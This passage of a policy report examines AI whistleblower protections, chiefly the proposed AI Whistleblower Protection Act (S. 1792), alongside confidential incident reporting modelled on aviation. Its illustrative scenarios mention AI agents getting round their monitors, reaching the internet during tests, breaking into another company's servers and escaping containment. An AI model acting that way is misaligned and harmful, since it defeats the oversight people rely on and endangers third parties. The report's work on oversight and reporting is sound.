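The FAA also depended on Boeing, on a smaller scale, when it investigated Barnett's complaint. FAA investigators interviewed staff in the storage area and read records, but the figure of 53 lost parts came from Boeing's own investigation. Boeing had researched 45 records by then and still had 176 to go. Barnett's report was useful even so, because the FAA reached a conclusion against Boeing, but the agency left the company to work out how big the problem was. If managers had closed records without looking for the parts, as Barnett alleged,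 a later check of open records would have missed those parts.

Sam Mohawk, who investigates quality problems at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, alleged in a June 2024 complaint to OSHA that Boeing knew in advance about an FAA inspection in June 2023 and moved most of about 60 parts it was storing outdoors, including rudders, so that inspectors would not see them. He also said a manager told staff to delete records of defective parts. He alleged that when he reported this through Boeing's internal system, the company sent his report to the managers he was complaining about. The subcommittee published these allegations while its inquiry was still under way, and they are not its findings.

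The FAA caught some problems itself. According to Mohawk, its inspectors noticed the parts that remained outdoors and made Boeing add storage space and staff. In 2016, an FAA audit found that a Boeing policy let technicians accept certain tests they had no authority to accept. Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to fix it. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that within four months of that promise, Boeing adopted another policy that the FAA later said appeared to get round inspection requirements.

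A government office that received reports about AI could easily become more dependent on companies than the FAA is. An FAA inspector can walk through a factory and see a rudder left out in the rain, but most of the evidence about a model is on the developer's computers. If an evaluator reports a dangerous test result and officials only ask the company to look into it, the company could run a weaker version of the test and truthfully report that the model passed. Officials would need to get the original logs, question staff without their managers present and repeat the test themselves. A whistleblower can help by telling them which test and which version of the model to ask for.

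### A confidential system for AI incidents

NASA runs a similar system for railways, and says people in healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed their own. Some researchers have proposed one for AI. It could collect reports of incidents such as a test environment that accidentally gave a model access to the internet, an agent that got round its monitor before somebody noticed, or a safety evaluation that gave a false result because the answers were in the model's training data.

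The strongest argument for a confidential reporting system in AI is the one that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). If a company keeps a near miss to itself, others may repeat the mistake with worse results. Suppose a configuration error lets an AI agent at one developer reach the internet during a test, and an engineer stops it within minutes. The company fixes the error but tells nobody. A month later, another developer using the same software makes the same mistake, and its agent breaks into somebody else's servers. Existing public databases of AI incidents would miss the first event because they rely heavily on news reports. California's incident reporting rules would usually miss it too, because most of them apply only after somebody has been hurt.

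Removing names from reports would hide AI company staff much less well than it hides pilots. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, and a report of a misheard altitude near a busy airport might have come from any of hundreds of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about an unusual agent in an unusual test might fit only one company and one team of six people within it. An analyst could delete the details that point to the team, but other developers might need those details to prevent the same failure.

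The office running the system could wait until it had several similar reports and publish them together, or send technical details only to developers' security teams. It could also accept reports from cloud providers and from businesses that use the models, which would increase the number of possible sources. Waiting would make the lessons safer to publish, but the delay would matter because companies release new models every few months.

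The incentive to report would also have to be different. Pilots file reports partly because the FAA can suspend their licences but usually doesn't if they report an honest mistake. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and are more likely to worry that their employer will fire or sue them for revealing confidential information. The 2016 trade-secret immunity would not help with most near misses, because it covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. Congress would have to protect these reports, or the companies would have to agree to let staff make them.

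Engineers would also have to trust whoever ran the system. The Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI has relevant expertise and, like NASA, cannot punish anyone, but engineers might not report to it if they doubted its independence from the White House.

Even a well-run confidential reporting system would not replace whistleblowing. Suppose an engineer forgets to block a test environment's connection to the internet, and her manager notices but runs the test anyway to meet a release date. Other developers can learn from the engineer's mistake without knowing who she is, and she is more likely to admit it if nobody will punish her. But an official investigating the manager's decision would need his name, the messages he sent and the name of a witness, and a system like NASA's would delete those details.

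A single office could not easily promise the engineer that it would not keep her name while also building a case against her manager. It would be safer to have one office for mistakes and another for misconduct, and to tell people before they file which reports will be passed on with their names attached. Otherwise, an engineer who thought she was reporting a mistake in confidence could become a witness in an investigation of her manager.

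## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a bill before Congress, would give AI workers a whistleblower statute written for their industry, as nuclear and aviation workers already have. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would forbid employers to punish people who report certain dangers, security weaknesses and violations of law involving AI. It would not set safety standards, create an agency or pay rewards.

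### What a worker could report

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. "Emerging" means roughly as capable as the state of the art at the time. A lapse counts even if nothing has been stolen and the company has not broken a law or a promise. For example, an engineer could report that hundreds of staff accounts are able to download a model's weights. But the definition might not cover the weights of a model that newer ones have clearly overtaken, even if the older model is still dangerous.

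The bill defines an AI violation as either any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may create a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The second part applies even if no law was broken and, unlike California's SB 53, has no minimum number of victims.

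Supporters of the bill have criticized the phrase "failure to appropriately respond." Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique for AIWI and the think tank CARMA, write that no other federal whistleblower law uses such language. They would delete the phrase because they fear a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the worker has no protection.

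They also argue that it doubles what a worker has to prove, because she must establish both the danger and the inadequate response. This is slightly overstated, because the bill protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She could be wrong about the response and still be protected, but she would have to show that her beliefs about both the danger and the response were reasonable.

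Read literally, the phrase also leaves an employee's first warning unprotected. If a tester finds a danger and emails her manager the same day, the company has not yet had time to respond, so it has not failed to respond. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since the bill is plainly meant to protect internal reports.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays them for their work. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power and is not limited to safety staff. It would therefore cover billing engineers and contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. The bill's definition of AI is broad enough that a nurse could report a hospital's unsafe system for sorting patients, but it excludes common products that merely contain AI, such as word processors.

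Inside the company, a worker could report to a supervisor, or to a colleague whom she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. Outside it, she could report to:

- the "appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress.

The list does not include the press, the public or external evaluators, so the bill would probably not have protected the conversations Tomek Korbak had with METR before OpenAI fired him.

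The bill may also leave out reports to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI. CAISI doesn't regulate anyone, and its parent agency, NIST, describes itself as non-regulatory. An employee who reported a bioweapons result to CAISI, the federal office best able to understand it, might have to argue in court that she had told an "appropriate regulatory official". SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting reports to any "federal authority".

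S. 1792 may protect reports to state agencies. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, but S. 1792 omits that word, so the bill arguably covers reports to California's Attorney General. However, a breach of state law is not in itself an AI violation under the bill. An employee who reports that her company ignored its SB 53 framework would have to show that this also broke federal law, left a danger unaddressed or exposed the technology to theft. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state AI laws to the definition of a violation.

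### What happens after retaliation

The bill bars employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against whistleblowers, including in the terms of "post-employment". It protects only "lawful" acts, so a whistleblower who broke into a restricted server to get evidence could lose her claim.

A worker would first complain to the Labor Department, under the same procedure and contributing-factor test that aviation workers use. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not delayed it in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Aviation workers, such as John Barnett at Boeing, do not have this option.

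An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Under S. 1792, a worker may have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation, and she cannot sue until she has complained. The bill sets no deadline for the complaint, but the aviation procedure it borrows does. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but sets its own deadline of 180 days. A worker who waited four months to complain under S. 1792 might therefore lose both the complaint and the lawsuit. The bill's longer time limits apply only to lawsuits. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the limit as at least three years, and Gitau and colleagues describe it as six years from the retaliation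 or three from discovering it, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to provide for injunctions while a case is pending. The aviation procedure already offers some of this protection, because the department must order reinstatement if its investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. But the investigators very rarely rule for workers, so workers would be better off if they could ask a judge directly for an injunction.

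### A warning before a model breaks out

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. Suppose she is a safety evaluator at a private San Francisco developer that plans to test a model's hacking skills next week. An earlier version got past the same barriers, so she tells her manager that this one could reach the internet and attack another company. He replies that the test can't wait. She writes to the FBI, and the company fires her before the test begins.

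Nobody has broken a federal law yet, so the first branch of "AI violation" does not protect the employee. The security definition probably doesn't either, because it concerns technology that a person could acquire, and a model that escapes to look for information has not necessarily been acquired by anyone.

Her best argument is that the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The danger is specific because she can name the model, the weakness and the date. Whether it is substantial depends on what the model could reach. If the model could disrupt hospitals, the threat to public safety is clear, but the company might describe a break-in at a software firm as a commercial loss. She could answer that a model able to attack one company without instructions could attack others. Her manager's reply is good evidence of a failure to respond. If he had promised extra monitoring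 instead, the two sides could argue for years about whether that response was "appropriate".

The Act would probably protect her. Sayidali and colleagues reasonably call her position under current law unclear, but she has more possible protections than they suggest. SB 53 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the escape could cause a catastrophe on the scale that law requires. If her employer had federal contracts, the statutes for contractors' staff might protect her too, but the table assumes that it has none.

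| | Current law in California | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger she must reasonably believe in | A specific and substantial one that could lead to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it | A substantial and specific one to which the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Same report by an engineer outside safety | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Same report by a contractor | Not protected | Protected |
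| Report to CAISSI instead of the FBI | Presumably protected | Unclear |
| Back pay | Not specified in SB 53 | Double, with interest |
| Forced arbitration | SB 53 leaves it in place | Banned |

### Progress in Congress

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced the House companion bill, H.R. 3460. Bullock and Arnold point out that Obernolte also led a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, so the bill appeals to some opponents of heavier rules. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

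In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of this bill every year, so an amendment can become law without its own final vote. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

It is uncertain whether the protections in the June amendment became law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated December 8, has nine divisions, including bills on forests and water projects, so lawmakers were willing to attach unrelated measures. None of the divisions' titles mentions AI or whistleblowers, but the amendment could be a section inside one of them, such as the last, "Other Matters".

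The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it shares several features with Grassley's bill, S. 1792, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

Newer bills focus on the companies. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after the Hugging Face breach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It is not settled whether any of these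 bills will include its own whistleblower protections.

New federal laws that impose safety duties on AI companies and create a regulator could help whistleblowers even if those laws include no whistleblower protections. S. 1792, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports to any regulatory agency, so it would automatically cover reports to the new regulator. If S. 1792 failed, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would still protect employees who told the regulator that a company had breached its new federal duties. Employees in states with weaker laws might be able to warn a powerful regulator but lose their jobs for doing so.

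Another risk is that Congress overrides state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition had already warned that overriding state laws would take away protections for AI whistleblowers, starting with the states' safety standards. The warning is sound for California because if Congress suspended SB 53's duties, employees could no longer report breaches of them, and S. 1792 would not replace those duties. The three proposals that Transformer describes would leave stronger state laws in place.

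### The case for the bill, and objections to it

Supporters argue that staff often learn about dangers long before officials do. Ganz and Koch cite research finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is an imperfect comparison, because investigators can check a false invoice against the accounts, while experts may disagree about whether a test result shows a danger. But the figures suggest that formal checks miss a lot that employees notice.

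Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would burden companies very little. Companies would have to refrain from retaliating, but they would not have to delay products or file paperwork. They would have to pay to defend against weak claims as well as strong ones, but this is still much less burdensome than licensing or compulsory audits. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report while still protecting employers' legitimate interests.

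Organised opposition to the bill has been hard to find. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from industry in June 2025, and in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Bullock said "at most" the bill doesn't go far enough. The main objections come from the bill's supporters, the debate over SB 53 and the experience of other agencies.

Business groups complained that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in SB 53 is too subjective, and the same complaint applies to this bill. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has protected reports of such dangers for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. An AI company's lawyers could look to cases like that of Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief. These precedents address most of the complaint, although they offer little guidance on how to judge a model's capabilities. They also don't clarify "failure to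 appropriately respond", which no court has interpreted in this setting.

Bullock and Arnold note that the bill protects only reports to officials or inside the company, not to the media or watchdog groups. It therefore wouldn't protect a disgruntled employee who gave a rival the company's secrets, such as a training method, which is another concern a company might have about the law.

The trade-secret problem may be worse for the employee. The bill protects only lawful acts and gives her no immunity from a trade-secret lawsuit, while the 2016 immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. Ignoring a danger would be an "AI violation" under S. 1792, but the bill does not make it illegal. If the evaluator gave the FBI a confidential test report about a lawful danger, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. She could reply that the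 lawsuit was retaliation, but she would first have to win the argument over whether the disclosure was lawful. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI whistleblower laws grant immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, which would solve this problem.

A more serious concern is that recipients could leak the reports. A worker could send details of a dangerous capability to any member of Congress, and the bill would not require the member to store them securely or keep the worker's name secret. The bill's defenders can point out that people may already write to Congress and that the rules on classified information would still apply. The bill could guard against leaks better by naming a secure office and encouraging workers to use it, while still protecting those who report elsewhere.

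Finally, agencies might receive too many reports. The bill covers AI in almost every kind of business, and two people sent the SEC nearly half of its tips in fiscal 2025. But the SEC pays awards and S. 1792 would not, so nobody could profit from sending in guesses. An agency could also handle many unconfirmed concerns if it had the staff to sort through them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

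### Contracts, outside testers and equity

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the proposals. The first is that the bills void a confidentiality agreement only after someone has made a report. They cite a March 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that broad agreements discourage reports even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which targets the agreements themselves. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended with an $18 million penalty.

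Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows how large this gap is. He had not reported anything to an official when OpenAI threatened his equity. S. 1792 forbids retaliation for providing information, so it would probably not have protected him, even though the controversy over those contracts helped produce the bill. A ban on the contracts themselves would have protected him if someone had enforced it. The SEC's retreat from such cases since 2025 suggests that Congress should let workers sue over the contracts too.

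The second gap is that the bills cover only people the company pays. Developers rely on academics and evaluation organisations, who often test models for free. A developer can cut off their access if they find something embarrassing. If an evaluation organisation fires an employee because a developer demanded it, she may have a claim against the organisation but not against the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

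Congress has had to broaden a narrow definition in a whistleblower law before. According to two senators cited by Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it.

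The third gap is that S. 1792 does not specify whether back pay includes shares that had not yet vested, and a California appeals court has held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer with that pay were out of work for two years, double back pay would come to about $2.2 million with equity and between $1 million and $1.2 million without it.

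Sayidali and colleagues also find it unclear whether the bill would stop a company from cancelling shares that a worker already owns. The bill protects workers more clearly here than they suggest, because it forbids discrimination "in any other manner", including after employment ends. A company that cancelled a former employee's shares because she had written to the FBI would struggle to argue that this was not discrimination. Adding a sentence that explicitly covers equity would still spare her a long court dispute over the point.

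Gitau and colleagues also propose letting the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $100 million, far more than SB 53 allows. Their proposal would also treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise.

One proposal would let whistleblowers on visas stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaints are pending. Someone who loses a sponsored job may otherwise have to leave the country long before a court awards back pay. Because this protection could tempt people to file weak claims in order to stay, the proposal would require credible evidence that the employer acted against the worker because of a report.

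Advocates have not settled whether laws should protect public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, recommend protecting them when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But Ganz and Koch's own guide, published the same month, advises American legislators against protecting them.

### An office to receive the reports

Ganz and Koch write that it is "equally important" to have an agency with the power to act on what whistleblowers report. Their guide asks several things of any agency that receives reports about AI:

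- It should have technical experts on AI, or ready access to them.
- It should accept anonymous reports, and protect both the information and the identity of the person who sent it.
- It should acknowledge a report and send substantive feedback by fixed deadlines, as the EU requires.
- It should regularly publish anonymised figures on how many cases it receives, how they end and how long they take.

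S. 1792 would protect workers who report to the officials it names, but it would not require any of those officials to read the reports.

Protection would still be useful in some cases. Many employees raise a problem with a manager first, and a manager who cannot fire them for doing so without legal risk has more reason to address it. The FBI already has the power to investigate an employee's report that model weights were stolen. A congressional committee that can demand documents would benefit from an insider who knows which logs to request.

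The evaluator who warned about the hacking test is in a worse position. The FBI agent who opens her email has no crime to investigate and no authority to postpone the test, and may not know enough about AI to judge whether she is right. She could eventually win double back pay even if her warning had no effect on the test.

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models could fix this, but Congress could improve the bill without waiting for one. It could add a section that names one office, probably CAISI, and protects reports made to it. The section could also require the office to answer each report by a deadline and pass urgent cases to an agency with more power. The office would need more money and staff than CAISI has now. Ganz and Koch believe that potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they expect nobody to act. If Ganz and Koch are right, a guaranteed reply from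 someone who understands the problem might persuade more people to report than double back pay would.
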